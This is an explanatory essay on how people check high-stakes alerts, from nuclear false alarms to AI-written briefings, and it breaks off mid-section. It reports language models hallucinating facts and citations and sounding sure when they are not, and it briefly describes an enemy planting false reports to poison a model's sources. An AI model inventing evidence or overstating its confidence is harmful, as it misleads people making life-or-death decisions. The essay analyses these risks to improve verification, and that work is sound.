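# Persuasive AI-generated evidence and human verification of high-stakes alerts

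## Machine alerts and the people who check them

A machine alert is a report from a detector or computer that a dangerous event is happening or likely, and it calls for a decision. Hospital monitors raise alerts about failing patients, bank software about fraud, and early-warning satellites about missile launches. Some alerts are false alarms, raised when the event is not happening. Where acting on a false alarm could do serious harm, organisations usually have a person, the checker, decide whether the alert is true before anyone acts on it.

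Making a detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but also causes it to miss more real events. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes this trade-off as a continuing problem. American satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor, but other things on the ground and in the atmosphere give off similar heat. In 1979 duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences about odd readings and sensor adjustments, and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 the figures were 2,159 and 69. None of these was an attack, so people who check such alerts should reject almost all of them.

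### From the sensor to the decision

The American missile warning system of 1980 is a convenient example because Hart and Goldwater described it publicly. Satellites detect the infrared glow of a missile's burning motor shortly after launch, and ground radars track the missile itself some minutes later. Heat and radar echoes are different physical phenomena, so whatever causes a false satellite detection is unlikely to cause a false radar detection at the same time.

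Computers then turned the readings into counts of missiles, mostly at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command whose headquarters lay inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers; the Pentagon's command centre; and a backup in Maryland. Duty officers at all four posts read the counts off displays. If they thought a threat possible, they conferred with one another, then with senior commanders, and as a last resort with the president. They had little time, because a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and one launched from a submarine can take less.

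A checker on this chain can check an alert in four ways. At the sensor, the checker can compare the reading with a second sensor's. At the computer and the communication line, the checker can ask whether someone is running a test, whether a component is broken, and whether other posts are seeing the same thing. At the display, the checker can ask whether an enemy would do this and whether a real event would unfold in this order. The checker can also wait at any point, because a real missile will eventually show up on radar, but waiting leaves less time to respond.

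SAC and the Pentagon received data on submarine-launched missiles directly from the sensors as well as NORAD's processed version, so their officers could compare the two.

### November 1979: a realistic attack on the live display

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way. The attack was a test scenario that had got into the live warning system, which automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a memo that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the display was false (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). The Pentagon's duty staff called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that includes the president.

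Officers exposed the false alert by comparing it with other sensors. The satellites and radars were both working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no submarine missiles. According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the mismatch within a minute, and the conference judged the attack spurious in under six minutes. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents, recounts that ten fighters still took off, as did the president's emergency airborne command post, without the president aboard.

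Accounts differ about the cause. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) repeats the familiar version, in which a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this "wrong tape" story a distortion. By its account, software being tested on NORAD's computers crossed into the regular display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Wright also says bomber crews went to their planes, whereas Brown wrote that the military activated no nuclear-armed aircraft.

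The accounts disagree more seriously about the checking itself. According to another National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning screens lit up that an attack was under way, which conflicts with Brown's six minutes. Brown was defending a system he was responsible for, so his timings deserve some caution. Nobody in these accounts disputes that the real sensors gave no warning.

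Brown also assured Carter that a new rule about test computers had made a repeat impossible. In March 1980 test data went out as real data twice in two days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). The second time, an operator in Australia had set a switch to the wrong position. Staff recognised the error at once because the organisers had told every user about the test 72 hours in advance. NORAD eventually moved its software testing to a separate site at a cost of $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) by the GAO, Congress's auditor.

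### June 1980: random numbers

At about 2:26 in the morning on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Seconds later it showed 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes in, SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards it showed 220, all of which had supposedly landed already. These figures come from Brown's next memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

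Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They gave three reasons: the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow any sequence a real attack would, and different posts were seeing significantly different attacks.

The fault lay in how NORAD tested its communication lines. It continuously sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty integrated circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The false numbers never appeared on NORAD's own screens, which received their data by another route, so the people best placed to correct the message could not see it. NORAD later added a display of its outgoing messages and changed the format of the line test. SAC instructed its duty officers that, under most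 conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feed before rousing the crews.

Hart and Goldwater were satisfied with the humans' performance because people caught the machinery's error. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, is less impressed. According to his minute-by-minute reconstruction, *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), NORAD assessed the information as false at 2:40. The Pentagon's duty officer still escalated to a threat assessment conference at 2:49, and two minutes later the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The senators explain the escalation as a way of ending the incident and making sure that everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig calls this "way too generous", and his argument seems stronger. The officers quickly stopped believing the display, but they kept following procedures written for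 people who might still believe it. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false numbers came back and SAC's crews started their engines again.

Robert Gates, later Defense Secretary, told the best-known story about these years. He wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke to a 3 a.m. call reporting first 250 missiles and then 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to ring the president, another call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but the hour fits the night of 3 June 1980 at least as well.

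### September 1983: five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A siren sounded and the word "launch" appeared on a red screen. The system then reported four more launches, and the computer changed its message to "missile strike". Petrov told the BBC, in *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. Petrov correctly reported to his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellite had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds, and the software had processed it as missile launches.

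According to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, Stanislav Petrov decided the missile alert was false for three reasons: five missiles seemed an odd way to begin a nuclear war, the detection system was new and he did not entirely trust it, and ground-based radars were not confirming the launches.

Of Petrov's reasons for doubting the alert, the small number of missiles is the best supported. "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles," he told the Washington Post in 1999 (quoted in Sweeney's *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, 2022). Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019) also lists the lack of radar confirmation, but Podvig, who relies on David Hoffman's interview with Petrov, does not. In Podvig's account, the operators could look at the image from the satellite's sensors, and it did not confirm the computer's detection. Ground radar can detect a missile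 only once it has climbed above the horizon, some minutes into its flight, so the lack of radar confirmation could have reassured Petrov as he waited but could hardly have prompted his first suspicion.

He also told the BBC that the system's certainty made him distrust the alert. A detection had to pass 28 or 29 separate checks, and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all in those circumstances.

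Podvig's account differs from the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war by withholding the warning. He says the alert had already gone up the chain of command automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, before Petrov gave his assessment. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching anything, so Podvig thinks the danger was "somewhat exaggerated". Petrov's judgement is still just as impressive. He later put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50, and he felt sure it was false only when 23 minutes had passed and nothing had exploded.

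### Trusting machines too much and too little

Asking whether the event made sense was of little use to checkers in 1979, because a test scenario is supposed to resemble an attack. It helped in 1980, when the numbers were gibberish, and in 1983 it was the main way they recognized the false alarm. How much checkers can rely on this question depends on how convincing the false alarm is, and they were fortunate that the two later ones were unconvincing.

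They also had to be willing to contradict a computer. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) worry in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that people in a nuclear crisis could end up "surrendering their judgment to the system". The events of June 1980 give this worry some support. The officers had satellite and radar data showing no attack, and Podvig finds it telling that they still gave so much weight to a display of random numbers. Petrov thought that his colleagues, professional soldiers trained to obey, would have reported the alert as a real attack.

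Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. Brown warned Carter against it in 1980, though not by that name, when he told him that repeated false alarms must not lead anyone to ignore a real one. Soviet operators widely regarded their warning systems as unreliable. Podvig counts this distrust among the reasons false alarms went no further, but it would have been much less helpful in a real attack.

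All three famous cases are false alarms, so a checker who disbelieved every alert would have a perfect record in them. A checker needs discrimination, the ability to accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, which no one can measure from false alarms alone. Petrov's case shows that a person can be right to overrule a machine that reports high confidence, but not how often people overrule machines that are right.

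### Machines that also give reasons

A decision support system is software that analyses information and advises a person, who makes the decision. Older systems mostly apply if-then rules written by experts. Horowitz and colleagues note that militaries have used this kind of automation in nuclear operations for decades. It works well in predictable settings but often badly in situations the experts did not foresee.

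A generative model, by contrast, learns patterns from a very large collection of text, images or other data, and then produces new material of the same kind. A language model writes text a small piece at a time, picking each piece from the continuations that its training has made likely. This procedure does not check the text against a record of what is true. Engineers can connect the model to a database or a sensor, which helps, but the model still composes the final wording in the same way. False content that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

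*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of a model's development. During the initial training on text, a model learns regularities well, so spelling errors become rare because spelling has rules. A stranger's birthday follows no rule, and if it appears only once in the training text, the model has almost nothing to learn from. The paper shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

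Later training ought to teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing always scores better on average than admitting ignorance, however small *p* is. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which is nine points at a threshold of 90 per cent. A guess then raises the expected score only if *p* is greater than *t*.

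Hallucinated text is hard for a checker to spot because it reads like any other text. An invented intelligence report looks like a real one, whereas the stray 2s in the false missile alerts of June 1980 looked random.

The old warning systems gave the checker little to read. Petrov had a word on a screen, a number of launches and a reliability rating. A decision support system built on a generative model could give the same officer a paragraph on why an enemy might open a war with only five missiles, a picture of the launch site and a list of sources. Some of this could be useful, since true alerts need explaining too, but it would also directly address the doubts on which Petrov relied. How much it should change anyone's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often such material accompanies real events than false alarms. Podvig asks readers to imagine the 1980 display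 as a situation assessment generated by a sophisticated AI program. He points out that a call to NORAD might not settle the matter if nobody there really knew how the program had reached its assessment.

*A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Eurasia Review, describes a hypothetical case that, like the false alarm of 1979, begins with an exercise. Someone inserts a fictional missile strike into a war game. One AI assistant summarises it, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and recommends an urgent response. The exercise label is lost along the way. The officer at the end of the chain has three documents that agree, all based on the same invented event. In 1979 officers could check satellites and radars that had no connection with the test scenario, but this officer would first have to discover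 that the three documents share a source.

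## When supporting material counts as evidence

The officer with three agreeing documents has plenty of supporting material, meaning text, images, charts or citations that accompany an output as reasons to believe it. Reading the documents more carefully will not reveal their evidential weight, which is how much they should change the checker's belief. Evidential weight is different from apparent credibility, which is how believable an output seems to the checker, whether or not good evidence supports it. The likelihood ratio measures evidential weight. It is the probability of seeing the material if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Material that is equally likely to appear in both cases has a ratio of 1 and no evidential weight, however well written it is.

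Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) give an example from neuroscience in *Phantom Evidence*. Some programs use a recording of a person's brain activity to try to reconstruct the picture the person is looking at. Their image generators can produce a photorealistic picture even when the brain data contribute almost nothing. Suppose that genuine reconstructions look realistic 95 per cent of the time and spurious ones 90 per cent. Realism then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so it is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. A harder test is whether the reconstruction identifies the true picture among a hundred candidates. If genuine reconstructions pass 90 per cent of the time and spurious ones 1 per cent, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 90, even though the reconstruction looks no more realistic than before.

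Detail can mislead in a similar way, because a very specific story seems unlikely to arise by chance. Kamitani and Shirakawa use the term "phantom evidence" for the gap between the evidence an observer perceives and the evidence that exists. In their illustration, the observer assumes that a convincing output would arise by luck one time in a million, and so perceives a likelihood ratio of about 900,000. The generator actually produces convincing outputs one time in 50 even when nothing real underlies them, so the true ratio is 45. If someone generates twenty outputs and passes on only the best, the ratio drops below 3.

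### Bayes' rule and a worked alarm

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that tells a person how far to change a belief in response to evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), which applies it to evidence in court, gives a version in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so odds of 1 to 100 mean a probability of 1 in 101. The prior odds are the odds before the checker considers the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. For an alert, the prior odds should reflect the base rate, which is how often the event happens. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* applies this reasoning to the American warning system, whose sensors can miss a real attack or report a false one.

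The numbers in this example are invented. Before the alarm, the odds that an attack is under way are 1 to 100,000. The alarm is 1,000 times more likely to sound during an attack than otherwise. A generative model then writes a briefing that restates the alarm in fluent prose, and later writes another.

| What the checker considers | Ratio applied to the latest item | Odds of an attack | Probability |
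|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| The alarm | 1,000 | 1 to 100 | about 1% |
| The alarm and a briefing, correctly weighed | 1 | 1 to 100 | about 1% |
| The alarm and a briefing, overrated | 50 | 1 to 2 | about 33% |
| The alarm and two briefings, both overrated | 50 | 25 to 1 | about 96% |
| The alarm and a radar that shows nothing | 0.05 | 1 to 2,000 | about 0.05% |

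The briefing has a likelihood ratio of 1 because the model had only the alarm to work from, and would write the same briefing whether missiles are in the air or sunlight has caused a false satellite detection. Someone who learned of the alarm from the briefing should raise their estimate of the probability of an attack from 0.001 to 1 per cent. The checker already did so on hearing the alarm, so the briefing should not change their estimate further.

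The radar in the last row works independently of the alarm and would detect 95 per cent of attacks. It would therefore show nothing in 5 per cent of attacks, and it almost always shows nothing when there is no attack, so an empty screen has a ratio of about 0.05. Radar served as the same kind of check in the false alarm of November 1979. The ratio also depends on timing. In Petrov's first minutes, ground radar would have shown nothing whether or not there was an attack, so the lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence. Overrated briefings can also outweigh a good sensor. If they had already made a checker 96 per cent confident of an attack, the checker would still be about 56 per cent confident after seeing the empty radar screen.

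The alarm by itself is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds by a thousand, but it is still almost certainly false. Ignoring the prior odds is called the base rate fallacy. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on software that detects AI-written text, gives the example of a detector that flags 95 per cent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. If half of all essays are AI-written, 95 per cent of the flagged ones really are, but if only 1 per cent are AI-written, that figure falls to about 16 per cent, even though the detector's error rates are the same.

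Nobody can look up the base rate of nuclear attack, and a checker's prior odds should rise in a crisis. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the same alarm would bring the probability to 50 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia recommends trying a range of plausible priors to see whether the conclusion holds. The 1 per cent figure changes with the prior, but the verdict on the briefing does not, because multiplying any odds by 1 leaves them unchanged. Bayes' rule also doesn't determine what to do at 1 per cent, which depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting.

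### Several documents, one signal

The checker who reached 96 per cent overrated a restatement and then counted a second restatement as new. Multiplying two ratios is legitimate only if the pieces of evidence are independent in a particular sense. *Belief Dependence*, by the philosopher Zach Barnett, defines this sense for two people's opinions. Given that the claim is true, learning one opinion must not change the probability of the other, and the same must hold given that the claim is false. If the definition did not hold the claim's truth or falsity fixed, any two reliable people would count as dependent, since both are usually right and therefore usually agree.

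Multiplying the probabilities of events as if they were independent can do great harm when they are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case of Sally Clark, an Englishwoman whose two infant sons died within a few years of each other. A paediatrician told the court that the chance of one sudden infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. He squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two deaths, which assumed they were unrelated, although shared genes or surroundings could have put both children at risk. The court convicted Clark of murder, and an appeal court later overturned the verdict.

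The usual problem with documents is copying. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a paper that combines many indicators of whether AI systems are conscious, faces the same problem and cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a story in his newspaper and buys a second copy to check it. Two newspapers that relied on the same wire report would be better, but not as good as two that had done their own reporting.

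Barnett's test for copying is whether someone who knew the first opinion could have predicted the second with certainty. If a student, Chad, blindly copies a logic answer from Beth, his agreement adds nothing. If he checks the answer and would catch half of her mistakes, his agreement adds some support, with a likelihood ratio of 2, because he always agrees when she is right and half the time when she is wrong. Another philosopher, Lackey, objects that even a copier who checks nothing may add support by first judging the source to be reliable. Barnett replies that the support comes from that judgement and would exist without the copying. By the same reasoning, an analyst who forwards a machine briefing unread adds nothing to its credibility, while one who looked for errors and could have stopped it adds a little.

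In a hypothetical case in Eurasia Review, three AI tools turn one fictional missile strike from an exercise into three consistent reports. Suppose an officer started with odds of 1 to 100,000 that the strike was real and treated each report as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50. The three reports would multiply the odds by 125,000 and raise the probability to about 56 per cent, although no sensor had detected anything. The article warns that several reports of the same story are not independent confirmations, and that someone must establish whether the event happened outside the exercise.

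The officer is hard to blame, however. On Barnett's account, dependence is relative to what a person knows, and an officer who doesn't know that the second tool worked from the first tool's summary cannot predict that the reports will agree. The agreement then looks informative, and it may even be reasonable to treat it that way. The officer lacks the material's provenance, the record of where it came from and what was done to it. But an officer who knows that such tools routinely retrieve one another's output should discount their agreement, even without tracing a particular report.

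In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) distinguish several ways in which sources can depend on one another. Two doctors may use the same test results, talk to each other, or have had the same training. AI tools may likewise work from the same alarm, read one another's output, or run on models from the same family. In experiments that Pilditch and colleagues review, lay people failed to notice that sources with the same evidence were partly redundant, but they judged the effect of a shared background more accurately.

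When there are many items of evidence, even slight dependence between them can substantially weaken their combined support. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) calculates this effect for researchers who use interviews and documents to test explanations of events. In its main example, the combined evidence has a Bayes factor (a form of likelihood ratio) of 20.67 if the observations are independent. A correlation of 0.02 between them reduces this to 13.78, and a correlation of 0.30 reduces it to 2.21.

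Independent evidence is not always better, though. A second positive result from the same device is weaker evidence about the world than one from a different device, but it also suggests that the device is not just producing noise. Pilditch and colleagues point out that when the device's reliability is uncertain, this benefit can sometimes outweigh the loss of independence. This is a reason to repeat a measurement with a doubtful sensor, but not to ask a model for another summary of the old measurement.

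A briefing may also mix old evidence with new. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a briefing repeats the alarm and adds one new fact with a likelihood ratio of 3. For someone who had not heard the alarm, the whole briefing would have a ratio of 3,000. The checker has already heard it, so the briefing should raise the probability only from 1 to about 3 per cent. A checker who multiplies the odds by 3,000 will arrive at about 97 per cent.

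*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to prove that this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect, can make an informative AI recommendation worse than none. When the AI and the person have little information in common, the person benefits from the advice despite the mistake. With more overlap, the advice harms the person's decisions unless the AI is sufficiently capable. When the overlap is high, the person does better without the advice, and letting the AI decide alone gives the best results once it is good enough. The model assumes that people neglect the overlap and never learn to correct for it, so it cannot show how often real checkers make the mistake.

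### Harder cases

So far the briefings have mostly been restatements, but a generated summary can also point to a true fact that the checker missed. Suppose it mentions a log entry showing that engineers had scheduled a test of the warning system for that hour. The log entry is real evidence against the alarm, and the checker can go and read it. The summary is useful because it led the checker to the entry, and a tired checker with hundreds of pages of logs may have missed a good deal. Kamitani and Shirakawa prove more generally that processing a recording cannot add information about the event, but good processing can preserve information that the recording already contains.

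Summaries of supporting material are more troublesome, because a large archive nearly always contains something that fits. If a model reports confirming facts 90 per cent of the time when the threat is real and 30 per cent of the time when it is not, its report has a likelihood ratio of 3. That counts as evidence, but it raises the probability of attack only from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. It would take five independent findings of this quality to bring the probability above half, and running the same model five times would not supply them. Finding nothing is stronger evidence in the other direction, with a ratio of 10/70, or one seventh, which lowers the probability from 1 per cent to about 0.14 per cent.

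To use these ratios, the checker needs to know how often the model finds "confirmation" of false alarms. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend measuring this by running the whole procedure on cases where the thing it is supposed to detect is absent. Missile warning has a good supply of false alarms to test but no real attacks, so the other half of the ratio, how often the model finds confirmation of a real attack, has to come from simulations and guesswork.

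Now suppose that the model invents a confirming fact whenever its search fails. It reports confirmation every time, so the report has a ratio of 1 until someone checks the fact. If the fact is genuine, the ratio is 3 again. If it is a hallucination, the ratio is one seventh, because the model invents facts more often when there is no attack.

An alert can be correct even if the model invented some of the evidence for it. For example, a satellite might detect a real attack, and the model might add an intercepted order that never existed. Discovering the invention should make the checker less confident, but it does not refute the alert, because the satellite's detection is still equally strong evidence. A checker who believed the alert only because of the invented order would be right by luck, and would be persuaded just as easily in the next false alarm.

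An honest explanation can fail in the opposite way, by accurately describing a reading that is wrong about the world. In September 1983, a model could have correctly reported that the Soviet satellite had registered light of the expected kind and that the readings had passed the software's checks, even though there were no missiles. That account could still have been useful by making clear that the alert rested on a single satellite and prompting the checker to look for a second kind of sensor.

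### Error and deception

Nobody in these cases is trying to fool the checker, whether the misleading material comes from sunlight or a model's hallucination. But people can also fabricate material deliberately, and philosophers have long asked what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker who might be mistaken or lying.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main views of when a hearer may believe a speaker. Reductionists require positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, while non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is reason to doubt it. Critics object that the non-reductionist view licenses gullibility, for instance by allowing a reader to believe an anonymous blogger about whom they know nothing good or bad. One defence, which goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid,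 is that people naturally tend to tell the truth and have some sense of when not to trust a speaker.

That defence rests on human nature, so it gives little reason to trust a generated briefing. But the checker hardly needs to settle the philosophical dispute, because knowing that nearly all alerts are false is already a reason to doubt this one. Even a non-reductionist should therefore ask for positive reasons to trust the briefing. The most obvious source would be a record of how the model performed on earlier alerts, both true and false.

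Even a good test record may be useless against deliberate deception. Suppose the 90 and 30 per cent figures came from tests on accidental false alarms, and an enemy learns that the model searches news reports for troop movements. The enemy could then plant such reports until the model finds confirmation for 90 per cent of false alarms too. The ratio would fall from 3:1 to 1:1, and a checker relying on the old tests would not know it had changed.

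A deceiver can also choose what to fake. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models given information from outside sources adopted wrong answers more often when those answers were already plausible to them. The models also weighted messages differently depending on their stated source, even when nothing authenticated it. If an AI assistant briefs the checker on sensor data, a false message labelled as radar data could therefore influence the briefing even if no radar had detected anything.

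Deception also undermines the independence of sources. A satellite and a radar are unlikely to fail together by accident, but one enemy with access to both data lines could make both show the same false reading. That would take far more effort than planting a few news stories, so a real radar reading remains much better evidence than another document.

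## How fluent text makes a false output more believable

In the worked example, a checker gave a briefing a made-up likelihood ratio of 50 when it deserved 1. Experiments on readers give a better idea of how much people overrate well-written text, and which of its features make them do so. Most participants were members of the public judging exam answers, search results, news headlines or conspiracy theories, and none had to judge an alert.

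### Ease of reading

Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in information processing fluency. People notice that a statement feels easy but not why, and may take the ease as a sign that the statement is true. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People called the hard-to-read statements true about half the time and the legible ones slightly more often. Repetition has a similar effect. Many studies have found that people are more inclined to believe a statement they have met before, even a false one. Daniel Oppenheimer found in 2006 that needlessly long words made readers think an author less intelligent.

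Generated text is nearly always easy to read, so for alerts, repetition may matter more than readability. A checker who sees the same alarm on a display, in a briefing and in a summary of the briefing may find it more believable each time, even without mistaking the repeats for independent evidence.

### Length and confident tone

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports the best experiments on length and tone. Three language models answered exam or trivia questions and explained their answers. The 301 participants then estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to its answer, a figure ordinary users never see.

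In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Participants who read the models' normal explanations were more confident in the right one only about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They also tended to overestimate how often the models were right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at this.

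A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Some were long (a median of 115 words for one of the models), some were short (34 words), and some gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. Long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with none.

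Tone also had a strong effect. Participants trusted an answer most when the model wrote that it was sure, less when it wrote that it was "somewhat sure", and least when it wrote that it was not sure. This pattern held for each of the three models, whereas the comparison of long and short explanations used data pooled across models. Steyvers and colleagues point to a similar length effect in academic peer review, where people find longer reviews more persuasive even when they add no information.

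Length may persuade readers less when they have a stake in the answer. In a 1984 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, students who had no stake in a proposal agreed with it more when it came with nine arguments instead of three, even if the arguments were weak. Adding weak arguments did not persuade students whom the proposal would affect. A missile warning officer has a very large stake in whether an alert is real, but less time to decide than the students had.

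A confident tone can be useful if it reflects real confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the tone matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did not answer the exam questions any better, because they knew too little to improve on an answer they doubted. But models often sound sure when they are not. One possible reason is that people prefer detailed explanations, and developers train models on people's preferences. Another is that once a model has given an answer, it generates whatever text fits that answer best. If the second is right, a model that starts its briefing by reporting an attack will tend to write the rest as though the attack is real.

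Showing confidence as a separate label doesn't solve the problem, partly because people disagree about what the label means. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so there was no need to check again. Petrov concluded nearly the opposite in 1983, when the "highest" reliability rating made him more suspicious.

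Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, on topics that included gardening. Labels showing confidence or sources had a small effect on how people perceived an answer, and the effect vanished once they learned whether the answer was correct. Someone checking an alert has to decide before learning the truth, while the label still has its effect.

### Specific detail and official format

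There is much less experimental evidence on detail and format. Specific detail could create phantom evidence, because it seems unlikely to arise by chance. But experiments on AI text usually change the detail along with the length or the argument, so they cannot show how much the detail contributes. People don't examine every detail. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes a chatbot answer that treated a teacher as Portuguese and then referred to Beijing, which none of the evaluators noticed.

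A familiar format could make text more believable by suggesting that it came through the usual channels. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) comes closest to testing this, in an experiment with 4,927 American adults. Some participants saw information presented as ordinary search results, and others saw the same information as an AI answer. On average, participants trusted the search results more and were more willing to share them. The result for trust failed one of the paper's statistical checks, which the result for sharing passed. Participants were also told whether AI had written the text, so the experiment cannot separate a preference for the familiar format from distrust of AI.

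The false alarm of November 1979 is evidence that a familiar format can mislead, because a test scenario looked like a real attack. A language model can also imitate a familiar format, so the layout of a generated intelligence summary is almost no evidence that intelligence officers helped produce it.

### Citations

Unlike length and tone, citations are something a reader can check. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot whatever they liked. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links relevant to the answer, and others got links drawn at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

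Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and that five citations did no better than one. Making the citations random removed 0.27 points of that gain, leaving about 0.13. They say that even random citations increased trust, but their support for this is weak. The remaining gain is small, and their one direct comparison found no gain over answers without citations when people had checked the random ones. They have stronger evidence that participants seldom checked citations. Participants looked at the citations for fewer than 10 per cent of the answers that had them, even though the researchers counted hovering the mouse over a link as checking.

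Li and Aral tested the same question on a larger scale. They found that reference links increased trust in AI answers, and that broken or hallucinated links increased it as much as valid ones did. The increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics (inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and whether AI will replace jobs).

Citations raised trust in both experiments, but the results differ on whether bad citations raise it as much as good ones. This is likely because a random link looks wrong at a glance, such as a link to a recipe in answer to a question about history, whereas a hallucinated link can look relevant until someone opens it. Language models produce hallucinated links, so Li and Aral's result probably applies better to a generated briefing.

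The presence of citations is also weak evidence that an answer is right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that chatbots told to cite their sources did so in 86 to 94 per cent of answers, depending on the region. A model's citation rate was a poor guide to its accuracy.

Professional readers often take citations on trust too. Of the 30 peer reviewers who answered a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid references in research papers, 77 per cent did not check references thoroughly and 80 per cent had never suspected a fabricated one. These percentages are rough because the sample is small. Even readers who look at the references may judge them too generously. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* approved of one chatbot's references although most were barely relevant to the user's question.

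### Explanations for a wrong answer

A 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues suggests that people respond to the form of a reason, even when it explains nothing. Someone asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier. Adding that they had to make copies worked about as well as a real excuse when the favour was small, but did not help when it was large.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested how an explanation changes the effect of a wrong verdict from an AI system. Their 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines, some true and some false, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then gave its verdict, and participants could revise their rating. About half saw only a label, "this is true" or "this is false", and the rest saw the label with an explanation.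 Each participant got right and wrong verdicts in roughly equal numbers.

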